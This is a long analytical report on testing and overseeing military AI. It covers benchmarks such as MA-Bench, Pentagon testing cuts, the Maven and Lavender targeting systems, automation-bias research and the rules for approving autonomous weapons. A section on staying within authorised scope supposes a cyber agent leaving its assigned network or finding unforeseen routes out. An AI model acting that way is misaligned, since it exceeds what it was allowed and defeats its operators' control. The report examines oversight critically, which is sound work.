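The first difficulty is defining the task. Testers could measure how well a model summarises reports, but a user might then ask it to rank targets. Testers also can't easily find test data that the model hasn't seen, since suppliers train frontier models on much of the internet and rarely disclose exactly what they used. Operators can phrase the same request in hundreds of ways and get different answers. Test results may also no longer hold when the supplier releases a new version, perhaps a few months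 later.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) addresses some of these problems for one military task, mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff reads all the available information and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve documents for each, none of which had appeared online. Twenty models wrote briefs, and another model marked them against 1,257 requirements.

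The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those the writer had to infer. Each model's briefs contained, on average, three to five of the specific mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

Most failures were omissions, so an officer could read a brief and find nothing wrong with it. In one case the documents listed seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners", which is true but doesn't help anyone who has to arrange overflight permission.

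Experts often disagreed about what counted as an error. Four trained planners marked the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can score a model on such work, however many briefs it writes.

The results probably carry over to staff work better than to combat. The crises were realistic, but each model had to answer in a single response of at most 3,000 words, and some scored noticeably better without the word limit. A real staff would ask follow-up questions, and it would have less time and face more deliberate deception. Scale AI, where most of the researchers work, sells AI data and testing services, so it has an interest in showing that models need more data and testing.

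In the test, a content filter also cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence without explanation. All nine were in two of the ten crises, so an average would have hidden that the model was close to useless for a planner working on either of those two.

*WARBENCH* (2026) compared nine models on military decisions and found that open-source models did much worse than the leading closed ones when the terrain was complex or the two sides were unequal. Troops at the front may depend on a small open model, because open models are often the easiest to run on a laptop without a connection. They can learn little about its reliability from tests of the large model used at headquarters.

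### Staying within authorised scope

If a model can act as well as write, testers also need to check whether it does only what it was assigned. If Army Cyber Command sends an agent to search one network for intruders, the agent should not enter a neighboring network, even if it would find something useful there. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, as well as how often it performs its assigned task correctly.

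Good results on written work don't show that a system is reliable enough. The models tested in *MA-Bench* did best at listing the constraints on an operation, passing 72% of those items. But writing a limit into a brief is much easier than respecting it when breaking it would finish the job sooner.

The 3/*n* problem also applies to scope tests. An agent that stayed within bounds in 100 simulated missions could still leave them in up to 3% of real ones. At that rate, an army running 1,000 missions a day would have about 30 breaches a day. A more capable agent may also find routes out of its assigned area that the testers didn't think of, so a clean record from an older version is weak evidence about a newer one. Simulated networks are simpler than real ones, so tests could understate or overstate the risk. A real network might give an agent more reasons to leave its assigned area, or fewer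 ways to do so. It is safer to block access to everything outside that area and treat good behaviour in tests as a second line of defence.

### Who does the testing

Test agencies in the military services carry out most of the Pentagon's operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the more important ones, independently of the officials buying the system.

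Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office in May 2025. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026 (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

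Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons. In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. Some of the work may well have been redundant, and a shorter list of programs doesn't prove that anyone skipped a necessary test. But AI gives the office more to do, since software changes often and each change may need a retest. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News, 2026) described the same GAO review as a warning that fielding could outpace independent testing.

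Congress seems to want more from the office. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require it to make sure autonomous weapons and military AI work "against adaptive adversaries", Liang reports. That is the right thing to test for, but testing for it takes skilled people and repeated trials.

The defence law for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. A team led by the department's AI chief must finish the framework by June 2027 and use it to assess major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Many of the models in use today will be obsolete by then. The law requires performance standards and testing procedures but leaves their content to the Pentagon. Among other criteria, a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used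 by a team of 40 might escape the mandatory assessment even if it influenced many strikes.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the result and must record which models and versions they used.

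According to MeriTalk, the rule covers automated tests as well as ordinary code. This is sensible, because if one model writes both a targeting program and its test, it may misunderstand the requirement the same way both times, and the faulty program will pass. But the instruction doesn't limit how much code a person may approve in an hour, and AI can write code much faster than anyone can read it.

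### The cost of waiting

The best argument against long tests is that soldiers and civilians may die while an army waits for a better system. Suppose 50 attack drones reach a base each month, and the existing guns stop 30 while a new turret would stop 40. During each month of testing, ten drones get through that the turret would have stopped. Hegseth made this argument more generally in his January 2026 memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, when he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

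This could be right for the turret, provided somebody has checked whether it also shoots at friendly helicopters. Without tests, the estimate of 40 drones comes from the manufacturer.

The argument is weaker for software that proposes targets in a city, because the army already has ways of finding rocket launchers, and people living near a wrongly chosen target bear most of the risk of using the software early. Delay can still do harm here, since finding launchers sooner can save the people the rockets would have hit. A memo that applies the same answer to both systems, and to software for writing job descriptions, is too general to be much use.

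An army can often avoid the choice by fielding a system in stages. The turret could begin at a base with no friendly aircraft nearby. The targeting software could run alongside the existing process for a month, with analysts comparing the two and nobody acting on the software's suggestions. That would produce thousands of trials under real conditions, against a real enemy, at little risk to anyone. Staged fielding needs testers to study the results, so cutting their numbers might save less time than Hegseth expects.

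### What error rate to accept

Somebody still has to decide which test results are good enough, and international humanitarian law doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The obvious standard is that a system should make no more mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work. An army that demanded perfection would have to keep using a slower human process that might kill more civilians.

This standard is hard to apply because researchers have to measure human performance first, and they often don't. *MA-Bench* has no human scores, partly because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. Without them, a score of 62% might be worse than a good staff would get, or it might only beat a tired one. The ​standard also depends on which people the tester picks. A rested expert with an hour for each target would set a much higher standard than a junior officer at the end of a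 night shift, although the officer may be closer to what the army has.

A lower error rate can still mean more errors. If officers pick 100 targets a week and get 5% wrong, they make five mistakes. If software lets them pick 1,000 a week with 3% wrong, they make 30, even though the software has met the human standard. The software's mistakes may also cluster, because every unit using the same model will tend to misjudge the same kind of building, while a hundred officers will usually err in different ways.

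Campaigners could fairly object that comparing error rates treats a machine's mistake as equivalent to a person's, when a person can explain the decision and answer for it. Commanders could reply that a family killed by mistake is no better off if a human made the mistake. Both arguments have merit, but neither establishes what error rate would be acceptable.

A workable rule would set separate limits for missed targets and false alarms, fix them before the test, and cap the total number of wrong strikes as well as the rate. People outside the program should choose the limits, since its managers will want the system to pass. They should also compare officers who have the detector with officers who don't, under the same time pressure, because the army will never use the detector without an officer.

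Those human measurements are also becoming harder to get. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills. If it does, officers who have relied on software for five years would perform worse without it, and a baseline taken from them would set too low a standard for AI systems.

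## Keeping human judgement in targeting decisions

Even a well-tested targeting system makes mistakes, and armies rely on officers to catch them. Whether an officer catches a mistake depends heavily on how the target was processed before it reached the approval screen.

### From collection to damage assessment

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. In the US, analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews each have a part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Defense One (2026) also lists a "weaponeer", who matches targets with available munitions, and planners who turn the list of targets into orders for units. The table's information on the Maven Smart System's part in each step comes mainly from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does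 It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Step | Who does the work | What Maven can add |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone crews, satellite operators and intelligence agencies gather images, radar tracks and reports | AI models label possible targets in the images |
| Nomination | Analysts propose a target and explain how it serves the campaign | One map that combines all the sources |
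| Checking | Analysts and imagery specialists confirm what the object is | AI labels for them to accept or correct |
| Choice of weapon | A weaponeer picks a munition | A ranking of aircraft or missiles by distance, time and fuel |
| Legal advice | A lawyer tells the commander what a strike could lead to | Probably part of the file that the lawyer reads |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target | The evidence and the options on one screen |
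| Strike | A crew attacks | A way to send the order |
| Damage assessment | Analysts study what the weapon hit | Video and other sensor feeds |

Maven mostly influences targeting after raw intelligence is collected and before the final reviews. By the time a lawyer or commander looks at a target, software may have affected which objects analysts noticed and how high they ranked them. An early mistake can then look like an established fact.

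In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the program, described its screen as "Google Earth for war". It shows a map with white dots, each with details such as coordinates and whether the object is friendly. In drone video, a detected object appears inside a yellow box. The user can select the object, compare weapons and order a strike without changing systems.

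CSIS claims that this speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but cites no test of that. A yellow box shows an officer that software has found something. To judge a strike on a warehouse, the officer also needs to know when anyone last checked what the building was used for, how many of the sources are independent, and whether any analyst disagreed. The CSIS guide describes displays of distance and fuel but doesn't mention any of these.

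### Maven in the war with Iran

Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has confirmed that his forces used "advanced AI tools" against Iran, though DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

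More detailed accounts come from anonymous sources. Some told the Washington Post that Maven, using Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation of a strike on a school in Minab told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

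Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, which is worrying because staff would then have been relying on a check that Palantir never thought it was providing. One person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. This could prevent some bad strikes, but it also gives staff more reason to assume that a target without a warning is fine.

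Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the boldest claim about speed. He said that in the 2003 Iraq war, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning strikes on about a thousand targets, while in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His figures imply 50 to 100 hours of staff time per target in 2003, assuming ordinary working hours, and about five minutes in this war, even if that person worked 12 hours every day. Sankar was promoting his product, and other people presumably collected the intelligence and reviewed the results. But if he is even roughly right, the army has cut far more than clerical work.

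Before the war began, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, another check on targeting decisions, from ten people to one. Such teams map the civilians around a target and look for ways to attack it that are less dangerous to them. A hurried targeting officer is likely to skip this work.

Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the software largely did what it was programmed to do and that the people may have been unable to keep up. Outsiders can't test this because nobody has published the typical review time, the share of target nominations that officers rejected or the share of strikes that hit the wrong target.

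### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of a rushed human check comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. A second system, the Gospel, marks buildings rather than people.

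The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

The two sides agree that such a tool exists and that analysts use it when looking for militants. In a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained on video, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that compares people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army doesn't predict who is a militant. The IDF also doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

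Two numbers from the investigation have spread widely, and both are weaker than they sound.

The "20 seconds" of review is one senior officer's description of his own work on junior suspects, not a measured average. The officer, B., said that he checked only whether the target was a man, and that an assessment of harm to bystanders came afterwards. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper on automation bias, cites later reporting and calls the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect".

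If B. is right, lack of time wasn't his main problem. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and even 90 at 20 seconds each would take only half an hour. The procedure he describes required no other checks, so a longer shift or a shorter list would not have helped.

The 10% error rate comes from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. If the sample was 300, the true rate at that time was probably between 7% and 14%. However, B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, which would normally raise the error rate. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people marked would be 3,700, but the number of wrongful strikes is unknown because the sources don't say how many of the marked people were attacked. Checking whether the target was male would have missed most of the mistakes the officers described, such as marking a policeman or a brother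 who had borrowed a militant's phone.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias can lead an officer to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning, as some Central Command staff seem to have done. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, when people reject good advice because it came from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

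Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying military targets. Participants first identified a target by themselves, then received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. Comparing the two answers shows how much the advice changed people's judgement, which would not be clear from their approval of a recommendation alone.

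Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a one-day introductory course could make officers worse at checking AI. But the researchers didn't assign people to learn about AI, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain part of the pattern.

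In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may be the reason, but the army also selects its cadets, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. Because it took a median of 12 minutes, it can't show how the same people would perform seven hours into a night shift.

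*Black Box Warfare*, the largest recent military study, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). In two experiments, they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could kill many civilians, whereas many critics fear too much trust. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

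This seems to contradict the testimony about Lavender, but the two describe very different situations. People in an experiment know that researchers are studying their choices. By contrast, B. recalled superiors shouting “Bring us more targets”, and other officers said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Under that pressure, a soldier who distrusts a machine may still approve its suggestions. Experiments on individual judgement can't measure this pressure, which may matter more than people's attitudes to algorithms.

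### An officer with 144 seconds

Suppose an officer has to review 200 target nominations in an eight-hour shift. That allows 144 seconds for each, or 126 if the officer takes an hour of breaks. If 10% of the nominations are wrong, the officer will see 20 wrong targets. If the officer catches half of them and rejects nothing else, 10 of the 190 approved targets will be wrong, or one in 19.

The time available probably affects how many the officer catches. The table uses invented catch rates to show how much this could matter.

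| Nominations in the shift | Time for each | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 minutes | 4 | 80% | about 1 |
| 200 | 144 seconds | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 400 | 72 seconds | 40 | 30% | 28 |

Doubling the workload from 200 to 400 nearly triples the number of wrong targets approved, because the officer receives more mistakes and catches a smaller share of them.

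Better software helps less than one might expect, because an officer who seldom finds a mistake may stop looking hard. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers halved the error rate to 5%, only ten wrong nominations would reach the officer, but if the officer now caught only a quarter of them, seven or eight would still pass.

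### Whether such software can spare civilians

The best argument for decision-support software is that people were already doing targeting work badly. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. An analyst with ten hours for a target would have had about 18 minutes for analysis. If software gathered the data in an hour, the analyst could use the other nine to check who lives near the target.

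BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias, but the clinicians still made far fewer mistakes overall, so some over-reliance is a poor reason to reject a tool. Targeting differs from the study, however, because an enemy may try to deceive the people using the AI, and a military may use the time saved to order more strikes.

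An army can use the time AI saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The opening of the war with Iran fits that description, with US forces hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, though the number doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked each target.

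There is little evidence from earlier wars about how AI targeting affects civilians. The US military introduced Maven's algorithms in Somalia in December 2017, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars, found that civilian harm rose. Which American strikes used the algorithms remains classified, so other changes in the campaign could explain the rise. The finding is a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI targeting saves civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the harm.

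Shabibi also describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software did what its engineers built it to do, and the failure was in deciding what the vehicle's presence meant.

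To test the humanitarian argument properly, researchers would need records of which strikes used the software, how many civilians died in each, and how often officers rejected a target or chose a smaller bomb because of what the software showed them. They could then compare results for similar targets across units that received the software at different times. They should count total deaths as well as deaths per strike, because a lower rate can still mean more deaths if the number of strikes grows.

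The Pentagon is poorly placed to collect such data. In May 2026, its inspector general found that funding for its civilian-harm data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Officials who believe AI targeting protects civilians have the most to gain from restoring both.

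### Comparing the remedies

A cap on how many nominations each officer reviews would give officers more time for each one. The cap can apply to each officer rather than to the whole campaign, so the army can add officers when it has more targets. Commanders could otherwise fairly object that mobile rocket launchers could move before the next shift. Reviewing 400 targets a day for 12 minutes each would take ten officers on eight-hour shifts, who would cost very little compared with the weapons. A cap wouldn't have helped B., because by his own account he had to check only one thing.

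**Independent second sources.** A second officer who catches half of what the first one misses would reduce the 10 wrong targets to five. But a second officer, like a second sensor, will help little if both make the same mistakes. The rule should therefore require separate evidence, such as a recent photograph as well as an intercepted call, and count two reports based on the same database entry as one source. Some real targets will escape because only one source exists. An army might accept a single source for a radar in the desert but not for a building in a town.

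Targeting software could display a confidence score for each recommendation, so that officers spend longer on doubtful cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The most efficient policy in that experiment was to automate the confident cases and send the others to people. US policy requires people to select every target, so an army bound by it could send doubtful cases to people but could not automate the confident ones. A high confidence score can also rest on old information. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which people resisted bad advice better when they saw several separate data points than when they saw a single overall score. The screen should therefore also show the date of each piece of evidence and any reasons to doubt it.

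The West Point results suggest that training can reduce automation bias. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that they show a path forward, though cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. Simply telling officers they are responsible may achieve little, since a similar reminder didn't help in the hiring study.

An officer should be able to hold a target nomination without being punished for it, except when troops are under immediate attack. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly argues that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and allow an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Both protections could exist only on paper if superiors keep demanding targets. The army could track how often each is used. If no officer holds a nomination during a month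 of heavy bombing, officers probably don't believe they are allowed to.

I would expect independent sources and caps to help most, because they change what an officer can find out.

The others mostly change how hard the officer tries. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, makes a broader version of this point. It argues that armies can't keep their current model of oversight at machine speed and that allies should agree now on which judgements must stay human.

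### Measuring whether a check is real

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. Deciding what would demonstrate control is difficult.

The easiest measures of human review to collect are also easy to misread. A long review time may mean that the officer was studying the video or was away from the desk. A log can record that someone opened a file, but not that they understood it. An officer who approves every nominated target may be careless, or the nominations may be excellent.

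Seeded errors give a more direct measure. Testers secretly add nominations they know to be wrong and record how many the officer catches. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. With ten seeded errors per shift, an officer would see 200 in 20 shifts. If the officer caught 100 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 43% and 57%.

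A better measure than the catch rate is the share of valid targets that the officer approves minus the share of wrong ones, because an officer who rejected half of all nominations at random would also catch half of the errors. The officer in the 144-second example approves every valid target and half of the wrong ones, and so scores 50 points. Someone who approves everything or decides by flipping a coin scores zero. Statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests.

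Seeding carries a serious risk because a fake target that passes review could reach an aircraft. It is safest in a training queue that looks identical to the real one, but officers who can tell the two apart will try harder on the training queue. Armies could also borrow the design of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. For a random 5% of real nominations, the officer would judge the raw evidence before seeing the software's recommendation. If officers often reject a target at first and then approve it after seeing the recommendation, somebody should find out why.

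Neither method fully shows which real targets were valid. Damage assessment can confirm that a bomb destroyed a warehouse, but the rubble may not show whether it held rockets or flour. Testers also tend to seed the kinds of error they already know about.

An officer might catch every error planted in a test and still approve a wrong target because the crucial fact isn't on the screen. Before the Minab strike, according to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had recorded changes to the site in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Testers could plant contrary evidence in a separate system and see whether anyone looks for it before approving a strike.

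## Reviewing and approving an autonomous weapon

No officer approves each target of an autonomous weapon, so most of the checking has to happen before a unit receives it. Lawyers must review every new American weapon. Some autonomous weapons also need a policy review, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the rules for this policy review, and its latest public text is from 2023.

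### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected, though software may help find them and steer the weapon towards them. A specific group could be one formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model". A weapon that can choose from whatever tanks it finds is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

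Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior approval. Neither do autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed boats on operations. The last exemption covers weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

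| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | Defends people, fires at equipment |
| The same turret, set to fire at people climbing the fence | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Drone that hunts for any tank in a valley | Yes | A type of tank is not a specific group |
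| AI agent that attacks computer networks | No | The directive excludes cyber tools |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | No | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The exemption for base defence is sensible because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a mistake will usually destroy a machine rather than kill a person. Excluding software that ranks targets is harder to justify now that armies use it to prepare so many strikes.

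The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge which category it belongs to. It should document why a weapon is exempt, and it can ask a working group of Pentagon staff for advice. A program manager who wants to avoid senior review therefore has some room to describe a weapon so that it appears exempt.

### Who signs and what they check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign before development and again before fielding. The third signature comes from the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

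| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and place | The weapon finishes its attack within the limits its users intend, or stops, or gets new input from an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to anyone who isn't a target | No separate item |
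| Failure and interference | The design minimises both the chance and the consequences of failure | Protections are in place, and staff monitor for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Trained operators can understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off |
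| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

For weapons that use AI, officials also check consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

The two gaps in the last column may be unintentional. The directive's general testing rules cover limits on time and place, and a lawyer would certainly consider bystanders. But the officials who approve fielding are the last people who could stop a weapon that is dangerous to civilians, so it would be better to ask them about that danger directly.

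The directive also doesn't specify how many unintended attacks are acceptable. It defines minimising failure as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the signatories have to choose a level for each weapon, and the public is unlikely to learn what they chose.

In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver paragraph doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date. Other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review, even when the senior review is waived. If waivers expired, a commander could still use a badly needed weapon quickly, but it would have to pass the senior review to stay in use.

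Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. When campaigners asked a Pentagon official about this in January 2023, he said he could not comment on individual systems. There may have been few weapons to review, or the military services may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without naming any weapons.

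Britain's procedure is based on a treaty, Additional Protocol I. Article 36 obliges Britain to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and military lawyers carry out the review. The article does not require senior officials to approve autonomous weapons separately, specify how states should test them, or oblige states to publish their findings. The American directive's written requirements are more demanding, but a defense secretary can rewrite them, while Britain could not abandon its legal review without breaking the treaty.

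### What “appropriate levels of human judgment” means

The directive's central standard requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "state transition matrix", but not this phrase. Liang notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

There is a reasonable case for not fixing the minutes of review or the number of approvals required before a weapon is used. The crew of a turret facing twenty incoming drones can't study each one, while a commander planning to bomb a warehouse may have days. A single requirement would be too strict for the turret or too loose for the warehouse.

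The requirements around the phrase also give it some meaning. The directive requires controls that operators understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, a way to switch it off, and limits on when and where it operates. An official who approved a weapon without these would break the directive under any reading of "appropriate".

A weapon can meet all those requirements and still leave the operator knowing little about what it will hit. One official might think it enough that a commander chose the area and the type of target, while another might want somebody to have looked at the particular target. The directive doesn't specify which standard applies, so the outcome depends on who holds the office.

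A more useful standard would be whether the operator knows, at launch, which objects the weapon may attack, where and until when it may attack them, and which civilians are likely to be there. Reviewers could test this by stopping operators during an exercise and asking them. The standard would suit both the turret and the warehouse because it sets no fixed time for the decision.

### Taking a jammed drone through the process

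Suppose the US Army wants to buy the drone from the earlier example. An operator picks out a truck on the video feed, jamming cuts the link fifteen seconds before impact, and the drone continues toward the truck.

If the software only follows the truck that the operator picked, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. The directive expressly includes in this category weapons that steer themselves during the last part of the attack. But the category depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. If the truck passes behind a barn and the drone starts following a bus instead, the directive treats that as a failure, not as autonomy. A drone that switched to the wrong vehicle one time in ten could therefore still be semi-autonomous. The ordinary tests ought to stop it, but the three officials would not review it.

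If engineers add a search function, the drone will look for another truck of the same model when it loses the first. A model of truck is not a specific target group, so the drone now selects its own targets. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is attacking rather than defending. The directive covers weapons with both kinds of mode, so the army must submit the drone for review even if crews would rarely use the search function.

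In an intermediate case, the operator marks a particular convoy of six trucks, and the drone chooses one after the link fails. This drone probably counts as semi-autonomous too, because the operator selected the group. But it could still strike a farmer who joined the back of the convoy after the operator last saw it.

In the first review of the searching drone, the limits on time and place would matter most. A drone flying at 30 metres per second can travel 450 metres in fifteen seconds and 18 kilometres in ten minutes. If it can fly in any direction, the area it could reach grows from about 0.6 to about 1,000 square kilometres. An operator might know roughly who is in the smaller area, but hardly anyone could know who is in the larger one.

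The directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to either end the attack or get more input from an operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it must end the attack if it can't stay within its limits. As long as it is inside its permitted area and time, the directive allows it to keep searching without a link.

Designers also need to plan what the drone does when an attack is ended, because a drone with a live warhead has to come down somewhere. It could fly home, disarm itself or crash in a place the operator chose before launch. Reviewers should ask for a demonstration under jamming, particularly if the jammer also blocks satellite navigation and the drone can't determine its exact position.

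Before a military fields the weapon, testers would need to fly it thousands of times against decoys and among civilian lorries to show that it very rarely attacks the wrong vehicle.

The army must also watch for changes after approval. A version with new software, targets or surroundings needs a fresh review if it differs "substantially" from the one officials approved. Suppose the supplier updates the recognition software every week, first adding a newer model of truck, then fuel tankers, then vans. Each update might be too small to count as substantial, but within a year the drone could be attacking vehicles that nobody discussed at the review. The army would prevent this by comparing each version with the approved one rather than with last week's.

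### Why armed forces want the autonomy

The simplest military argument for autonomous weapons is that an enemy can protect a truck with a jammer if every drone stops its attack when it loses its link to its operator.

Suppose a unit launches ten drones at ten trucks, and jamming cuts off seven of them just before impact. If those seven miss, the unit hits three trucks. If the drones can finish the attack by themselves and five of the seven succeed, it hits eight. Without this ability, the unit would need about 27 launches to hit eight trucks, and each launch puts its crew at risk.

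This argument is strong for the drone that follows one truck but weaker for the drone that searches. Following the truck already restores most of the capability lost to jamming, and a person still selected the target. The search function helps only when the truck escapes, and then nobody has looked at what the drone will hit.

The case for more autonomy relies on speed. If a hundred drones attack a ship from several sides, a crew approving its shots one by one will probably lose the ship. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter, the Pentagon predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war and the progress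 of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

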